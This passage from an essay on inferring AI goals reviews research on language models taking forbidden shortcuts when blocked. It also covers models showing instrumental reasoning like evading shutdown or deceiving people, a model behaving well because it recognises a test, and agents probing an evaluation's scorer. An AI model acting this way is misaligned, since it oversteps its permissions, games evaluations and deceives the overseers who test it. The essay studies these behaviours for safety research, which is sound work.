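| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

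Blocking the official procedure made the shortcut necessary and raised its use by 15.7 percentage points. Even then, in more than four out of five runs, the models did not use it and usually left the task unfinished.

The comparison between the two permitted versions is closest to removing the door from the maze. Models that took the shortcut only to finish the task should stop once it no longer helps, and its use fell from 17 runs to 1. Because the shortcut was permitted both times, a change in the rules can't explain the difference. No version made the shortcut both forbidden and useless, so the comparison doesn't show how much usefulness matters when a shortcut is forbidden. The blocked procedure is a less clean test because, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, it combined the blockage with the ability to get round it.

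Raising the stakes is a poor substitute for varying how useful the shortcut is. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 to a model and the official procedure works 96 per cent of the time, about its average when it was open. A shortcut that always works then adds only 0.04. Doubling the stakes raises that gain to 0.08, while blocking the official procedure at the original stakes raises it to 1. The critical stakes may have had no effect because they gave the models little extra reason to take the shortcut, just as a more valuable chest gives an agent no reason to fetch a second key.

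The averages also combine very different rates across models and tasks. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each, which suggests a true rate below about 2 per cent for each model on these tasks. The results are therefore much better evidence about a few combinations of model and task than about language models in general.

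The models' messages mostly fit the view that they took the shortcuts to complete their tasks. An audit supported this view in 83 of the 86 cases. In 78 of those, the model's ordinary text connected the shortcut to its task, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. Other language models did much of the auditing, and nobody has established that people would classify the cases the same way.

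In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the researchers again blocked the official procedure on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers gave them an approved way to report the blockage, which counted as completing the task, the number of runs with shortcuts fell to 4. A model whose only goal was to finish would be expected to switch to reporting if that was easier. But a simple reminder of the policy had the same effect, so the reporting option may not have caused the drop.

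The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts suggests that the models took shortcuts in order to complete their tasks, but it doesn't show whether completion was their final goal or a means to something else, such as approval. Distinguishing between these would require another experiment.

### Changes during training

If language models pick up such means during training, their behaviour might show when. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, from successive stages of its training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. At each stage, the researchers gave the model the same 76 scenarios, and another language model judged whether its responses showed reasoning such as evading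 shutdown or deceiving people:

| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 of 76 (25.0%) |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 29 of 76 (38.2%) |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 of 76 (46.1%) |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 of 76 (22.4%) |
| RLVR, final version | 9 of 76 (11.8%) |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise and a later decline. Most of the rise came before RLVR began. The further increase to step 200 was only six responses, and the versions saved just before and after that step scored 34 and 38 per cent, so the increase may be noise. The decline is better supported. Between the first and last versions in the table, 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to not instrumental and only 3 changed the other way. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in fifty. The paper gives slightly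 different p-values for this comparison in its abstract and main text, but all are below 0.05. The score of a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, although the researchers tested only its first and last versions.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 88 per cent of the final version's responses but on only 55 per cent of those from step 200. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens (pieces of text). If later versions reasoned for longer, more of their responses would have been cut off before they stated a plan, and the rate would have fallen without any change in what the model would do.

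These scenarios ask a model what it would do, and some invite scheming. One asks how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including steps people might not notice. A model could give a scheming answer because the question seems to call for one. It could also give fewer such answers after training because it has learned not to express that reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues accept that their results don't establish an internal goal, and suggest looking inside the saved versions of the model to tell these possibilities apart.

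### Inferring a language model's reward

Researchers have also applied IRL directly to language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) used Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin approach to infer the rewards behind the models' outputs, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews the field.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used the Bayesian version in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, then compared each trained model's continuation of a prompt with the original model's. They treated the trained model's text as preferred and inferred a probability distribution over rewards, each a weighted sum of features of the text. They divided the data into five rounds, starting each round from the result of the previous one, and the distribution narrowed every time.

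They then trained the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself or breaking off. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, and the text stayed fluent. This check is useful because it tests the reward in training instead of only measuring its fit. But a narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward if the features leave out something important, as they did for the rocket pilot.

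The method also can't separate means from ends, because it treats every response as a complete run with a single action. This has the same effect as setting gamma to 0. If an assistant asks a question in order to give a better answer later, the observer would have to conclude that asking questions is one of its goals. The simplification is more reasonable for toxicity, which a reader can judge from one response.

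Two more recent methods try to make the inferred reward easier to understand. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) follows a model's behaviour through training and describes the reward as a short weighted list of objectives in plain English. If two objectives always rise together, it is again hard to divide the credit between them. *IR³* (2026) infers a separate reward network from the behaviour of a model trained on human feedback, then examines that network for features that encourage the model to exploit its reward. Because this network is a reconstruction, it can't contain more information about the original model's goals than the behaviour and assumptions used to infer it.

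### The case for behaviour

The strongest argument for relying on behaviour comes from what it means to have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number:

goal-directedness = average log-probability of the agent's choices under the best goal-based model − average log-probability under random choice

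The goal-based model is a noisily rational agent pursuing a given goal, with its noise level chosen to best fit the behaviour. For example, a mouse that can go left or right goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting goal-based model predicts its choices with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a model that assumes random choice. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

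This score makes a claim about goals testable without a theory of the agent's inner workings. It also works better than a success rate for incompetent agents, because a clumsy agent can still choose more predictably than a random one. But the score only measures evidence, and it depends on which outcomes the observer thought to include. MacDermott and colleagues warn against applying it to a language model with the model's own text as the outcome, because any model that always gave the same reply to the same prompt would seem perfectly goal-directed towards that reply.

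The measure also can't always show whether an agent wants a key or the chest it opens. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent will seem at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. They call this a *pseudo-terminal goal*. Suppose a machine opens the chest for any agent that has a key. An agent that takes the key 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise walks away, scores 0.19 for wanting the key and 0.19 for wanting the chest. If the agent had to walk to the chest itself, its later steps could distinguish the two goals, so the theorem would no longer apply.

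Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that this only shows the need for better experiments. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues learned something about why models take shortcuts by changing one fact about them. MacDermott and colleagues accept that understanding a network's internal workings could make it easier to tell which outcomes an agent pursues, but in 2024 they thought the methods were too immature and behavioural measures more practical. The patching experiments give that view some support.

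### The case for looking inside

Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why behaviour may not be enough. One is that an agent can fail because it lacks an ability, as in the larger mazes. Behavioural tests can partly account for this by measuring the ability separately. The other is that an agent with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal. More testing may not help, since the agent could behave well whenever it recognises a test.

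Suppose a model values keys but expects researchers to retrain it if they find out. It might then leave useless keys alone during tests so that it can get more keys later. It could behave in the tests exactly like a model with no interest in keys, so even a thousand clean runs would not help tell the two apart. Such a model would have to recognise tests reliably, which would be difficult. *Instrumental Choices* reports clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, though models may have suspected more often without writing it down. In one run with a blocked procedure, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." This shows that a test can become one of a model's reasons for acting, though not that the model would have behaved differently elsewhere.

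Written reasoning falls between the two kinds of evidence. It can reveal a motive that the actions leave unclear, but it is also an output of the model and may not accurately describe how the model chose. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used both actions and written reasoning to judge that the agents in a real security incident seemed primarily motivated by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked.

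Researchers who can read a model's internal activity still have to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann warned that a variable named "chest" might track something else, and the same warning applies to probes. The CoinRun agent's value estimates also pointed to a goal that it did not act on. Bellot and colleagues proved limits on prediction that give researchers a reason to look for evidence beyond behaviour, but those limits don't show that current methods for reading a model's activity can supply it.

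### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A fair contest would need models whose goals the experimenter already knows. Starting from the same language model, a team could train three kinds of copy:

| Copy | In ordinary mazes | In mazes it recognises as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only the goal tile | Leaves useless keys | Leaves useless keys |
| Also likes keys | Fetches useless keys | Fetches useless keys |
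| Also likes keys but hides it | Fetches useless keys | Leaves useless keys |

Training a copy to like keys might not work, so the team would first have to check that it had, using many ordinary mazes with longer detours and keys that open nothing. Two groups of auditors would then try to identify the copies without knowing how the team had trained them. Both groups could design any mazes that the copies could recognise as tests, but only one could examine the copies' internal activity. The experiment is designed so that the group that saw only behaviour couldn't tell the first kind of copy from the third. If a coin toss decided which of these two kinds each of twenty copies was, the other group would classify at least fifteen correctly by guessing only about one time in fifty.

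The auditors should also have to change a copy's behaviour in a way they had predicted. In a copy that likes keys, they would try to suppress the internal state they thought represented the liking. If they were right, the copy would stop fetching useless keys but would still fetch one when a door blocked its way. If it stopped fetching keys altogether, they might only have damaged its ability to recognise or use them.

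The auditors might succeed on copies deliberately trained to have a secret but fail on models that had developed one by themselves, because the deliberate training could leave unusually clear traces. They would need to repeat the test with copies that had learned to like keys as a side effect of other training, as the agents in Keys and Chests seem to have done. If examining internal activity gave no advantage there, behavioural tests would remain the better guide for now, even though they can mislead when an agent recognises a test. If it did give an advantage, behaviour alone would not be enough for any model that could tell it was being tested.
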